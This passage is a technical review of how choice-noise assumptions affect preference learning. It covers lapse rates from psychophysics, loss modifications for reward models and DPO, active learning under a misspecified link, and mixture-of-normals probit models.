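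In the three-item example, this model recovers the gaps of 1 and 3 exactly. However, the capped loss is no longer convex, so a fitting procedure can stop at a local optimum, and Li and Duan's guarantee no longer applies if the rest of the curve is also wrong.

The idea comes from psychophysics, the experimental study of how perception depends on physical stimuli. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, consider an observer who must say which of two presentations contained a faint pattern. They model the proportion of correct answers at stimulus intensity x as

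γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x),

where F is an S-shaped curve and γ is the rate of correct guesses, 0.5 in a task with two alternatives. Their λ is the distance between the top of the curve and 100%. It equals half the share of coin flips, because half of all guesses are right.

One of their examples has six blocks of 50 trials, with one trial left in the block with the strongest stimulus. The observer has made no errors in that block, and the fitted curve has a slope of 1.045 at the threshold. The observer then blinks on the last trial and guesses wrong. If λ stays at zero, the slope drops to 0.560. If λ can vary between 0 and 0.06, the fit gives a λ of 0.014 and a slope of 1.062, close to the original value.

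They then simulated observers with values of λ from 0 to 0.05, using seven ways of spacing the stimuli and between 120 and 960 trials. Fits with λ fixed at zero underestimated the slope by up to 30%. The bias was worst when the stimuli included easy ones, and it did not shrink with more trials. At 960 trials, the 95% interval often excluded the true value. Estimating λ from the data removed nearly all of the bias with 480 or more trials, but made the estimates less precise for some spacings.

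Fixing λ at a small positive value is simpler, but in the simulations it worked only if that value was within about 0.01 of the true λ. For one observer whose data Wichmann regularly fitted, λ ranged from 0 to 0.05, too wide a range for any single value.

### Why easy questions are needed

Wichmann and Hill found that the fitted λ was a poor estimate of the true lapse rate, even where fitting it reduced bias in the slope estimate. Lapses are rare, and most occur on questions where errors are already common.

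The logistic curve with 10% coin flips and β = 1 has the same slope at zero as a plain logistic curve with β = 0.9, so the two are hard to tell apart when the gap between options is small. At a gap of 1, they give the better option probabilities of 0.708 and 0.711, and separating these by two standard errors would take about 90,000 answers to that question. At a gap of 4, the probabilities are 0.934 and 0.973, and about 160 answers are enough.

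So we can't use a survey made up of close decisions to distinguish a careless respondent from one whose preferences are weak. This hardly matters, because over that range lapses act like a lower β, which leaves rankings unchanged. Lapses do damage on easy questions, where a learner can also detect them. A survey on kidney allocation could include a few pairs in which one patient has the stronger claim on every feature.

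Perception researchers do much the same. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of vision in mice, estimates the lapse rate from flashes about 16 times brighter than those used to find the threshold. *Psychophysics with children* uses 16 catch trials, questions that an attentive child should always get right. Most participants made no errors. One error corresponds to a lapse rate of 12.5% and two errors to 25%, so 16 trials are too few to give a usable value of λ, though they can detect gross inattention.

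An error on an easy question also need not be a lapse. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts only errors that persist at the flat end of the curve, since errors on the easiest stimulus tested may mean that the observer is insensitive or that the stimuli were not extreme enough. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* suggests that the influence of earlier trials on the current choice can also produce what look like lapses. In preference learning, whether a question is easy depends on the respondent's utilities, which the learner is trying to estimate. Someone who keeps choosing the patient that the survey's designers consider the obviously worse choice may simply disagree with them.

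### From the laboratory to reward models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), one of the papers that established training from human comparisons, uses the same correction. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. The reward model used the logistic link but assumed a 10% chance that the person responded uniformly at random. The researchers reasoned that raters have a constant probability of error, which does not fall to zero even when the difference in reward is extreme.

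In Wichmann and Hill's terms, that is a λ of 0.05, close to the 0.06 above which they would encourage the observer or find another one. The figure is plausible for hurried contractors, but Christiano and colleagues fixed it in advance and did not report a test of it. Their ablations, which remove parts of the method one at a time, do not remove this assumption. They also used synthetic answers from an error-free oracle, so they could not have shown whether the assumption helps with human lapses.

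Later work often describes the error as a flipped answer instead of a coin toss. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, includes simulated teachers whose answers flip with probability ε. The two descriptions are equivalent, because flipping 5% of answers produces the same probabilities as replacing 10% with coin tosses.

### Smoothing, correcting and bounding the loss

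Direct preference optimization also trains a language model with the logistic loss, where t is the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses. Three modifications of that loss are meant to limit the harm from wrong answers, but they are based on different assumptions about the errors.

Label smoothing treats every answer as slightly uncertain by counting the chosen response as preferred with probability 1 − ε instead of 1. The loss becomes (1 − ε)ℓ(t) + εℓ(−t), which simplifies to ℓ(t) + εt. The extra term pulls every gap towards zero. If a pair's answers are unanimous, the fitted gap stops at log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.94 for ε = 0.05, instead of going to infinity.

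A noise-corrected loss assumes that a known share ε of answers, the same for every pair, came out reversed, and undoes the effect on average:

[(1 − ε)ℓ(t) − εℓ(−t)]/(1 − 2ε) = ℓ(t) − εt/(1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the unflipped answers. Its extra term has the opposite sign to that of label smoothing, so it widens the gaps, which is the right direction when lapses have compressed them. With a constant flip rate, this correction assumes the same structural model of choice as the lapse rate and differs only in how it uses the data, although Kallus lists protection against corrupted labels among the approaches that abandon such a model.

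A bounded loss doesn't require an assumption about how often people answer carelessly. It limits how much any single answer can add to the total loss, on the view that an answer that strongly contradicts the rest is probably a mistake. One example is the squared difference between the answer, coded as 0 or 1, and its predicted probability, since this can't exceed 1. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, names it as a robust alternative to the log-loss for comparison data.

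Applied to the three items, again with unlimited data, these losses give the following results.

| Loss | First gap | Second gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True utilities | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Plain logistic | 0.81 | 2.11 | 2.60 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 5% | 0.68 | 1.68 | 2.47 |
| Squared loss | 0.86 | 2.17 | 2.51 |
| Noise-corrected, ε = 2.5% (too low) | 0.90 | 2.44 | 2.73 |
| Noise-corrected, ε = 5% (correct) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

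Label smoothing makes the compression worse. The squared loss moves both gaps closer to the truth but distorts their ratio more than the plain fit does. It has no outliers to discount, because the lapses are spread over all three pairs and the curve is wrong for each. The noise-corrected loss recovers the gaps exactly when the assumed flip rate is right, and it still helps when the assumed rate is half the true one.

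With limited data, the corrected loss can fall without limit. For a single pair, it subtracts ε from both observed shares before fitting the logistic curve. If only 3% of the answers contradict the majority and ε is 5%, one adjusted share is negative, and the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows. When a flexible network is trained on one answer per pair, this happens on every pair it can fit, including those where the answer was wrong. The plain loss also keeps falling as these gaps grow, but its slope approaches zero, while the slope of the corrected loss approaches a nonzero constant. The corrected loss therefore needs to be combined with another limit on the rewards, such as a penalty on their size or early stopping. Label smoothing limits the rewards by itself, which may be a good reason to use it even though it doesn't model careless answers.

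*Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification* (Yamasaki and Tanaka, 2023) shows that, for classification in general, label smoothing with level α (equal to 2ε) estimates probabilities correctly only if one reads (σ(t) − α/2)/(1 − α), instead of σ(t), as the predicted probability. With α = 0.1, this expression reaches 1 at a gap of 2.94 and exceeds 1 beyond it. As a noise model, it would describe people who stop making errors once the gap is large enough, whereas careless people would still make some.

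The robustness in their title refers to a modified version that smooths the predictions as well as the targets. This bounds the loss and keeps the ordinary logistic curve. As the smoothing level approaches 1, the modified loss becomes the squared loss. When the logistic model is correct, the modified loss uses data less efficiently than ordinary logistic regression. In one of their settings with a steep curve, it was 78% as efficient at α = 0.2, so it would need about 28% more data for the same accuracy. With a shallow curve, it was 98% as efficient.

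Yamasaki and Tanaka tested robustness by replacing 5% of a simulated dataset with copies of a single point. More smoothing generally reduced the error when that point was very unlikely under the true model. This contamination is harder to handle than ordinary inattention in one respect, because all the bad data bias the estimate in the same direction. But it is easier for a bounded loss, which can discount a cluster of extreme outliers.

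They also compared the two kinds of smoothing on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The ordinary version misclassified 7.8% of test images at α = 0.2 and 9.5% at α = 0.8, while the modified version misclassified 7.0% and 7.4%. In this test, squeezing the predictions, which many practitioners regard as the benefit of label smoothing, increased the error. Neither experiment used preference data, and a reward model has to get distances right as well as classes.

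### When preferences are almost certain

A learner that infers large gaps accurately faces another problem. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) study how much a small change in one choice probability alters the prediction for a pair that nobody compared. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of i over j equal the log-odds of i over k plus those of k over j.

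In the paper's example, the data give i a 99% chance against k, and k a 2% chance against j. Two slightly different training runs learn 0.9999 and 0.9801 for the first probability. The run with 0.9801 predicts that i beats j half the time. For the run with 0.9999, the paper prints a prediction of about 0.96, but its formula gives 0.995. Either way, a difference of two percentage points in the prediction for i against k moves the prediction for i against j from even odds to near certainty.

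Every smooth, symmetric link that rises from 0 to 1 must flatten in its tails, so the cause is not limited to the logistic curve. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that for any such link the sensitivity can exceed any bound. They also calculate how common high sensitivity is in the Bradley-Terry model. If both known probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the predicted probability would change more than twice as fast as one of them in about 7% of cases, and more than ten times as fast in about 0.3%.

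Careless answers can cause the small initial change. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.9999 and 0.02, and one answer in a hundred is a coin flip. The observed shares become 0.9949 and 0.0248, and a plain logistic learner predicts that i beats j 83% of the time instead of 99.5%.

Correcting for a known lapse rate would remove that bias, but it would make the estimate sensitive to small changes in the observed share near the top of the curve. If 10% of answers are coin flips, the curve flattens near 0.95. When the observed share on a pair rises from 0.945 to 0.949, the corrected gap rises from 5.2 to 6.8, while the uncorrected gap rises by only 0.08. The choice is between a stable estimate that is too small and a nearly unbiased one that sampling error can throw far off.

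Xu and Kankanhalli describe a similar trade-off in training. A developer can represent near-certain preferences and accept less robust predictions elsewhere, or weaken those preferences to make the predictions more stable. They think near-certain preferences may suit a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, while weaker ones may suit a general-purpose model. They also prove that models of rankings of three or more options have a smaller sensitive region than pairwise models, although rankings cost more to collect.

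Xu and Kankanhalli used direct preference optimization to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, one animal beat a second 99% of the time. They varied how often the second beat the third, and never compared the first with the third. The trained models' preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Some swings fell outside the region where the theory predicts high sensitivity, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to existing biases in the model and difficulties in optimization. The experiment confirms that trained models can be unstable in this way, but the additivity of log-odds explains only part of the instability.

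## How the noise model changes the speed of learning

With unlimited data, only the value the estimate converges to matters. Thirty answers about kidneys from one respondent are far from unlimited data, so how much information each answer provides also matters. The noise model determines how much each answer changes the estimate and, if the learner selects its own questions, which question comes next.

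### How much one answer teaches

An answer is informative about a utility gap if a small change in the assumed gap would make that answer much more or much less probable. The slope of the log-likelihood measures this. Under the logistic link, let p be the probability of choosing the first option. The slope with respect to the gap is β(1 − p) if the respondent picks the first option and −βp otherwise. Squaring both slopes and weighting them by their probabilities gives the Fisher information:

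I(t) = p·β²(1 − p)² + (1 − p)·β²p² = β²p(1 − p).

For any other link h, the same steps give h′(t)²/[h(t)(1 − h(t))], where h′ is the slope of the link.

After n answers to the same question, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(n·I(t)). With β = 1, reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 answers when the gap is 0 and about 15,000 when it is 5, because at a gap of 5 the respondent gives the same answer nearly every time. When the gap is near 0, the information per answer is about β²/4, so halving β quadruples the number of answers needed.

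When utility depends on features, the differences between the options' features matter too. For β = 1, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, write the information about the weights as p(1 − p)xxᵀ, where x is the vector of feature differences. A question therefore gives more information when the features differ more and when the answer is harder to predict. These conditions conflict, since a large difference usually makes the choice easy. With a single feature of true weight 1 and β = 1, a question that varies the feature by x units has a utility gap of x, and its information about the weight is x²p(1 − p).

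| Utility gap | Share picking the better option | Information about the weight | The same if 10% of answers are coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 0.151 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 0.439 | 0.248 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.283 | 0.065 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.089 | 0.004 |

For a respondent without lapses (second column), the information peaks at a gap of 2.4, where the respondent picks the better option about 92% of the time. If the respondent sometimes answers by coin flip, the peak falls to a gap of about 2.0 and is almost 40% lower. At a gap of 6, a learner that ignores the coin flips overestimates the value of the question by a factor of 25.

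If a convention fixes the scale of the weights and only their proportions are unknown, the learner instead gains most from questions in which large differences on several features nearly cancel, so that the respondent is close to indifferent.

Shen and colleagues tested eight rules for choosing which pairs of responses people should label when training a reward model, using two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. One rule selects the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to one half, and another selects those with the largest predicted difference in reward. Two rules based on the whole information matrix balance these aims, and they gave the most accurate and stable results. These rules calculate the predicted probability from the current reward model, so if the assumed link is wrong, they will misestimate how useful each pair is to label.

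A noisier respondent can be more useful than a reliable one. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) explains that answers from someone who never errs reveal which option is better but not by how much. If a respondent sometimes confuses similar options, those errors show that the gap between them is small. By the formula above, when the gap is 1, an answer from a respondent with β = 2.4 has nearly 100 times as much information about the size of the gap as one from a respondent with β = 10. In the paper's experiments, a learner that chose whom to ask did better than one that always asked the most reliable person. The paper assumes, however, that the learner knows each person's β in advance. Without that knowledge, the learner can't tell whether an error comes from a small gap or a careless respondent.

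### What the assumed β does to each update

Suppose two hypotheses about a respondent's weights are equally probable, and for some question one predicts a gap of +0.3 and the other a gap of −0.3. Under the logistic link, one answer multiplies the odds between them by

[1/(1 + exp(−0.3β))]/[1/(1 + exp(0.3β))] = exp(0.3β).

This factor is 20 if the learner assumes β = 10 and 1.8 if it assumes β = 2. After a single answer, the learner that assumes β = 10 is 95% sure of the sign of the gap, while the one that assumes β = 2 is 65% sure.

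If the respondent's true β is 2, about 35% of answers to this question are wrong. After five answers, the majority is wrong 24% of the time, and in those cases the learner with β = 10 assigns at least 95% probability to the wrong hypothesis. The learner with β = 2 favours the same hypothesis, but usually at odds of less than two to one. With equal prior odds and one repeated question, the assumed β changes only the learner's confidence, but it can change the conclusion when the learner has to weigh these answers against unequal prior odds or answers to other questions.

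Overestimating β is worse here than underestimating it, as measured by the log-loss on the true hypothesis, −log of the probability the learner gives it. Before any answer, this loss is 0.69. If the true β is 2 and the learner assumes 10, the expected loss after one answer rises to 1.11, so the learner would have done better not to ask. If the true β is 10 and the learner assumes 2, the expected loss falls to 0.47, compared with 0.19 under the correct assumption. Underestimating β wastes part of the information in each answer, so the learner needs five or six answers to become as confident as it could have been after one. That is a significant delay in a thirty-question survey, but more answers can make up for it.

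*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) studied this asymmetry in grid worlds, where a robot moves across coloured cells and its reward is linear in the colours. Simulated people gave demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, or commands to stop, with varying amounts of logistic noise. Each inference used five pieces of feedback. One learner always assumed β = 1, a second was given the true β, and a third estimated β from a calibration phase in which the person gave five answers for each of four known reward functions. Ghosal and colleagues measured the regret from acting on the posterior mean. The learner that estimated β did almost as well as the one with the true value, and much better than the default of β = 1 when people were very noisy. The default's disadvantage was much smaller when β = 1 was an underestimate.

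Their explanation is that a high assumed β makes the learner too confident in people's mistakes. If someone picks an option that is worse by Δ, the likelihood of the true reward function is at most exp(−βΔ), which shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also state that if the person never errs, the true reward function maximizes the likelihood whatever β the learner assumes. This is too strong, since a reward function that exaggerates the gap between the options makes the same choice even more probable. However, at any positive β, a correct answer does favour the true reward function over every one that ranks that pair the other way.

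Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people whose errors were systematic. Fitting β reduced regret when people were shortsighted or focused on the most intense moment of an experience, but it made no difference when they were overoptimistic about chance events. Even where fitting β helped, a learner given the exact bias often did much better. A well-chosen β can limit how much the learner infers from choices that contain unmodeled errors, but it can't correct for the direction of those errors.

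They then tested seven people, aged 21 to 58, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. For each reward function, the learner fitted β to the data from the other four. This improved learning from demonstrations and helped most when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback. It made no real difference for comparisons, because the participants answered them almost perfectly. The study's direct evidence that a wrong β spoils learning from comparisons therefore comes from the simulations, not from human answers. The participants also knew what they were supposed to want, unlike respondents in a moral survey.

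Ghosal and colleagues conclude from these results that it is better to err towards a low β when no good estimate is available. In one of their simulations, however, people had a β of 10 for comparisons, 1 for stop commands and 0.1 for demonstrations, while the default learner assumed 1 for all three. Using the right values was especially important here when choosing which type of feedback to request. A learner that underestimates how reliable comparisons are has less reason to request them.

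### How a learner picks its next question

Active learning aims to save questions by asking the most useful ones first. A widely used method is Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), which Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. After each answer, the learner goes through the following steps:

1. It draws a set of possible weights from the current posterior.
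2. For every candidate question, it uses the assumed link to calculate the probability of choosing the first option under each set of weights.
3. It scores the question by the entropy of the average of these probabilities minus the average of their entropies.
4. It asks the question with the highest score and updates the posterior by Bayes' rule.

The entropy of a probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the answer is certain. The score is the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which is the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty about the weights. It is high when the learner can't predict the answer because different sets of weights confidently predict different answers. If every set of weights gives even odds, the learner is just as unsure of the answer, but the score is zero. Houlsby and colleagues point out that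 a rule based only on the entropy of the learner's overall prediction doesn't distinguish these cases, and may keep asking questions that the respondent finds highly ambiguous.

Calculating the score this way is practical because the same batch of posterior samples can be used for every candidate question. For the probit link, Houlsby and colleagues also derive an accurate approximation that needs only the posterior mean and variance of the gap. The method is greedy, meaning that it optimizes only the next question rather than a whole questionnaire.

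An answer with two possible values provides at most one bit of information, which limits how fast any method of choosing questions can learn preferences. In *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019) use this limit to show that, for preferences described by d numbers, the mean squared error after i answers can't fall faster than in proportion to 2^(−2i/d). At that rate, halving the typical error takes d answers, even if the respondent never makes a mistake. They also derive an upper limit on the expected number of questions for one of their selection rules. The limit includes a term inversely proportional to the square of the answers' signal-to-noise ratio, so noisier answers raise it.

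### Why a wrong noise model enters twice

The learner uses the assumed link to predict answers in step 2 and to interpret them in step 4. For the two equally probable hypotheses above, suppose the learner can ask one of three questions, each scored in bits.

| Gaps predicted by the two hypotheses | Score if the learner assumes β = 10 | Score if it assumes β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 and −0.3 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
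| +3 and +0.5 | 0.003 | 0.14 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner asks the first question when β = 10 and the second when β = 2. For the second question, the hypotheses rank the same option higher but give different probabilities that the respondent will pick it.

Suppose the true β is 2 but the learner assumes 10. It expects 0.72 bits from the first question, although the answer provides only 0.06. It then multiplies the odds by 20 instead of 1.8, which leaves it 95% sure even though the answer is wrong about a third of the time. The expected gain from repeating the question drops to 0.16 bits, so the learner will first ask any other question that seems to offer more. With the correct β, the expected gain would fall only from 0.062 to 0.057 bits. The overconfident learner is therefore less likely to ask the questions that could expose its mistake.

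If the model is right, choosing questions this way does not bias the estimates. The choice depends only on answers the learner already has, so the likelihood remains correct. If the model is wrong, maximum likelihood converges to the weights with the lowest average divergence over the questions asked. Active learning changes the set of questions, so it can change the estimates. In the earlier example with true weights of 1 and 3, the same respondent and logistic link gave a ratio of 3.96 or 3.05 depending only on the questions.

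The same example suggests that active learning can sometimes help when the assumed link is wrong. Adding a close trade-off improved the estimate, and an active learner often selects close trade-offs when only the proportions of the weights are unknown. These questions depend little on the tails of the curve. The benefit disappears if people behave differently when they are undecided, as Flanigan and Si's simulated respondents did.

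### Active-learning bias

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, illustrate the problem with a parabola. A learner that assumes the correct form, βx², can estimate β from points in a narrow range and still predict well elsewhere. Fitting a straight line to those points doesn't allow this, because the line depends heavily on where the points lie. They define active-learning bias as the prediction loss, beyond that of the best parameters in the assumed family, that remains when a learner has chosen its own data. The loss is averaged over the cases the learner ultimately has to predict.

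In their regression simulations, with 1,000 runs of 100 observations each, adaptive sampling learned faster than random sampling when the assumed family contained the true curve. When the truth was quadratic and the learner fitted a line, adaptive sampling ended up with worse predictions than random sampling, and the gap generally grew with the degree of misspecification. The unrepresentative choice of points was enough to cause this. A chain of mistaken updates can't be the cause, because the optimal questions in linear regression don't depend on the answers.

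They also simulated a preference-learning task in which people accepted or declined gambles from a set of 200, each with one possible gain and one possible loss. The learner assumed that people maximize expected utility. When they did, adaptive questions reached the best-fitting model sooner than random ones. When the simulated people instead followed cumulative prospect theory, in which people can distort probabilities and weigh losses more than gains, adaptive questions led to systematically worse predictions. This misspecification is in the utility function, not the link, so the result does not show that a probit respondent would cause the same problem for a logistic learner.

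Assuming more noise than there was reduced the bias in both tasks. In the regression, raising the assumed standard deviation of the noise from 100 to 1,000 almost eliminated the bias. Sloman and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from better questions. When they kept the questions chosen under the lower noise level and raised the level only for the analysis, the benefit was nearly the same. They attribute it to the wider spread of the predictions. Wider predictions incur a smaller penalty when they miss, so part of the improvement may come from uncertainty estimates that better match the errors, and not from a better fitted curve.

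Assuming more noise in a choice model means lowering β, which Ghosal and colleagues also recommend when in doubt. Sloman and colleagues acknowledge that this leads to weaker conclusions from the same number of answers. They would rather researchers test the model first, and they suggest adding some exploratory questions to those the algorithm selects.

### When the link alone is wrong

Canal and colleagues tested this more directly, with a learner that assumed logistic noise and simulated respondents whose answers had normal noise. They represented 10,000 foods as points in a space built from nearly a million similarity judgments, and each simulated person as another point near their favourite foods. The learner tried to locate the person by asking 80 questions about which of two foods they preferred. Each result is an average over 50 trials in four dimensions.

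When the noise was logistic, as the model assumed, choosing questions by mutual information clearly beat choosing them at random. So did two approximations of this method, one of which takes much less computation. When the noise was normally distributed, every method located people less accurately, but the methods ranked in the same order. Canal and colleagues report the same pattern in a shorter version of the paper, using seven dimensions and 40 questions.

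The loss of accuracy can't be attributed to the wrong link alone, because the learner in the mismatched runs was also wrong about how the signal-to-noise ratio varies from pair to pair. It assumed that this ratio decays exponentially with the distance between two foods, but in the simulated responses the ratio was inversely proportional to that distance. The overall noise constant was fitted to data, so the learner's β wasn't arbitrary, and this may have protected the learner from the overconfidence described above. Eighty questions may also be too few for a small asymptotic bias to show, though few surveys have more.

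The same experiment also shows that modelling noise matters. Two existing methods chose questions without taking noise into account, though one of them asked each question several times and used the majority answer. In the matched runs, both did worse than asking random questions and analysing the answers with the Bayesian model.

### Moral preferences

Keswani and colleagues examined several kinds of error in a single setting. They simulated respondents with 3 to 15 features and up to 50 comparisons, and averaged over 50 respondents in each condition. They compared random questions with two active methods, BALD and one that asks about the pair closest to the current decision boundary. In every case a separate linear classifier learned the final weights, so a mistaken update under BALD's noise model could do harm only through its effect on the choice of questions.

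With response noise, whose effect depends on the utility gap, BALD still outperformed random questions at high noise levels. In one of the noisier conditions, it was already ahead after 20 comparisons. The boundary method lost its advantage as the noise grew. With preference noise, where the weights vary, the two active methods did no better than random questions at almost every noise level.

BALD's advantage over random questions also shrank when the learner assumed the wrong utility function. When respondents used simple if-then rules but the learner assumed linear utility, BALD was slightly better than random questions with many features and about equal or worse with few. It did better when respondents combined only a few features in ways the linear model missed. Its lead shrank as more of the relevant features were hidden from the learner.

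In the final test, respondents changed their minds partway through. With five features, BALD usually recovered and overtook random questions within 20 comparisons of the change. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, it often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because it still chose questions based on answers that no longer applied.

These simulations are consistent with the results of both Canal and Sloman. Active learning seems to tolerate a wrong assumption about the shape of the noise as long as the noise depends on the utility gap, but it seems to lose its advantage when the assumed utility function is wrong or preferences fluctuate. It is unclear which case is more common in moral surveys. In the kidney study that Keswani and colleagues discuss, participants answered 60 comparisons in each of ten sessions, and six of the comparisons were repeated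 in every session. On some of these six, participants departed from their own majority choice 10% to 18% of the time. Many participants' fitted weights also shifted noticeably between sessions, which suggests more than noise around a fixed utility.

### Limiting the damage

Recent work mostly tries to keep the gains from active learning while relying less on the model. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, a 2025 paper on Bayesian active learning under misspecification, tests rules that favour questions that are informative and keep the data representative of the cases that matter. These rules performed well in polynomial regression when the learner's model left out a cubic term, but they did worse than random sampling when the weight was shifted heavily towards informativeness. Like Sloman's first experiments, these results concern misspecification in regression, so the rules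 would need to be tested separately on preference surveys.

For robots, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports that more noise required more questions but increased the relative advantage of choosing them actively. A more flexible utility model mattered more for high precision. When true preferences were nonlinear, a linear reward model's error rate levelled off above 10%, while a Gaussian process, which can represent a much wider range of functions, kept improving.

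*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) instead makes the noise model more specific by replacing the single β with a separate value for each feature in each question. The robot sets these values based on which features it predicts the person will attend to, then picks the question with the highest mutual information. This could make answers much more informative if people attend to those features. If they don't, the mistaken assumption again affects both which question the robot picks and how it interprets the answer.

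A more cautious option is to leave β uncertain. Houlsby and colleagues show how to treat such a quantity as a nuisance parameter, which the learner averages over without trying to learn about it for its own sake. If β = 2 and β = 10 are equally probable, the first answer to the question with gaps of +0.3 and −0.3 multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by 4. If later answers to the same question contradict each other, the posterior moves towards β = 2 and the updates become smaller. This requires something else to fix the scale of the utilities, as the two hypotheses do here by specifying the gaps.

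The harm a wrong link does in the update is also easier to repair than the harm it does in the choice of questions. A researcher who later finds a better link can refit the old answers with it, and if the new model is correct, the algorithm's selection of questions introduces no bias. But refitting can't supply answers to questions that the algorithm skipped because of the old link.

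## Learning the noise as a mixture of normal distributions

A learner doesn't have to choose the link in advance. It can treat the shape of the curve as one more unknown and estimate it together with the utilities. One way to do this is to assume that the noise is a mixture of several normal distributions. The econometricians Geweke and Keane (1997), in *Mixture of Normals Probit Models*, used this assumption to generalize the probit model. With K components, the probability that a respondent picks the first option at a utility gap of t is

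F(t) = Σ w_k Φ((t − μ_k)/σ_k),

where Φ is the normal curve of the probit link and the sum runs over the components k = 1, …, K. Component k has mean μ_k, standard deviation (or spread) σ_k and share w_k, and the shares are positive and sum to one. The formula describes noise that arises in two stages: chance first picks a component, with probabilities equal to the shares, and the shock then comes from that component's normal distribution.

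### The shapes a mixture can take

With a single component of mean zero, F is the probit link Φ(t/σ). Components with the same mean but different spreads give a curve that is steep near zero and approaches 0 and 1 slowly, which suits a respondent who is usually careful but sometimes distracted. If one component's spread is much larger than any gap in the survey, its term stays near one half, so its share acts as a lapse rate. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a simpler mixture, the logistic curve with a lapse rate, to language models' choices.

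Components with different means can make the curve lopsided. Geweke and Keane simulated one distribution in which, in the notation above, two-thirds of the noise has mean −1.5 and spread 1, and the rest has mean 3 and spread 2. The noise averages zero, yet a respondent who values both options equally picks the first one 64% of the time, which in a survey of comparisons would be a preference for a position on the page.

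If the order in which the options are shown has no effect, the link must be symmetric. Independent shocks from the same distribution guarantee this, because their difference is symmetric around zero. Suppose each option's shock has a standard deviation of 0.5 in 90% of cases and 2 in the rest. The difference between two such shocks is then a mixture of three components, with standard deviations of 0.71, 2.06 and 2.83 and weights of 81%, 18% and 1%.

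When the component means are far apart, the choice probability has plateaus. This can describe a respondent who chooses almost at random until the difference between the options is large enough to notice. For example, with two equally weighted components with means of −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability of picking the better option is 51% at a gap of 1, 75% at a gap of 2 and 99% at a gap of 3.

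No finite mixture of normal distributions reproduces the logistic link exactly. At a large gap t, nearly all the mixture's errors come from its widest component, whose error rate falls roughly as exp(−t²/(2σ²)), where σ is that component's spread. The logistic error rate falls more slowly, as exp(−βt). Still, a mixture of three components with means of zero, shares of 25.2%, 58.5% and 16.3%, and spreads of 1.101, 1.731 and 2.747 stays within about 0.0001 of the logistic curve with β = 1 at every gap.

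| Utility gap | Errors per million answers, logistic link | One normal, spread 1.702 | Mixture of three normals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 119,000 | 120,000 | 119,000 |
| 5 | 6,700 | 1,650 | 6,700 |
| 8 | 335 | 1.3 | 293 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.002 | 22 |

At a gap of 10, the mixture predicts half as many errors as the logistic link, but even tens of thousands of survey answers at that gap would contain only one or two errors.

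### What the learner has to pin down

A mixture of three normals has eight free parameters: three means, three spreads and two shares, since the three shares sum to one. The logistic link has one, β. The learner has to estimate all eight from the same answers it uses to estimate the feature weights, and some combinations of values are impossible to tell apart.

As with the logistic link, a convention has to fix the scale. Geweke and Keane set one of the spreads to 1, which leaves seven parameters for three components. Flanigan and Si compare a mixture with the logistic link in simulations. They instead require the feature weights to sum to 1 and leave all three spreads free.

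Location raises a similar problem, because adding a constant to the utility gap and to every mean changes nothing. A model therefore can't estimate both an intercept and a full set of means. Geweke and Keane either drop the intercept or set all the means to zero. In a comparison model, two identical options have a utility gap of zero, so the gap has no intercept and the means can represent a preference for one position.

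The order of the components is also arbitrary. There are six ways to label three components, and all of them describe the same curve, so Geweke and Keane sort the components by mean or by spread. Sorting makes the components interpretable but doesn't affect the feature weights or the predictions.

If position is known to have no effect, setting all the means to zero reduces the number of parameters. With three components, two shares and three spreads remain. The curve is then symmetric, but it can't have plateaus, and its tails can't be thinner than those of a normal curve with the same error rate at moderate gaps.

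These conventions don't help if the questions are too uniform. In the earlier example with feature weights of 1 and 3, a respondent with normal noise answered questions that varied one feature at a time, so the learner had error rates at only two gaps. A logistic learner estimated the ratio of the weights as 3.96. A mixture with free means can fit the same two error rates with any ratio above 1, by bending the curve between the two gaps, so its estimate would come from its prior. A mixture with its means fixed at zero can rule out ratios below 3, but none above. Flexible mixtures therefore leave the ratio uncertain where the logistic learner was confidently wrong, and more answers to the same questions can't reduce that uncertainty.

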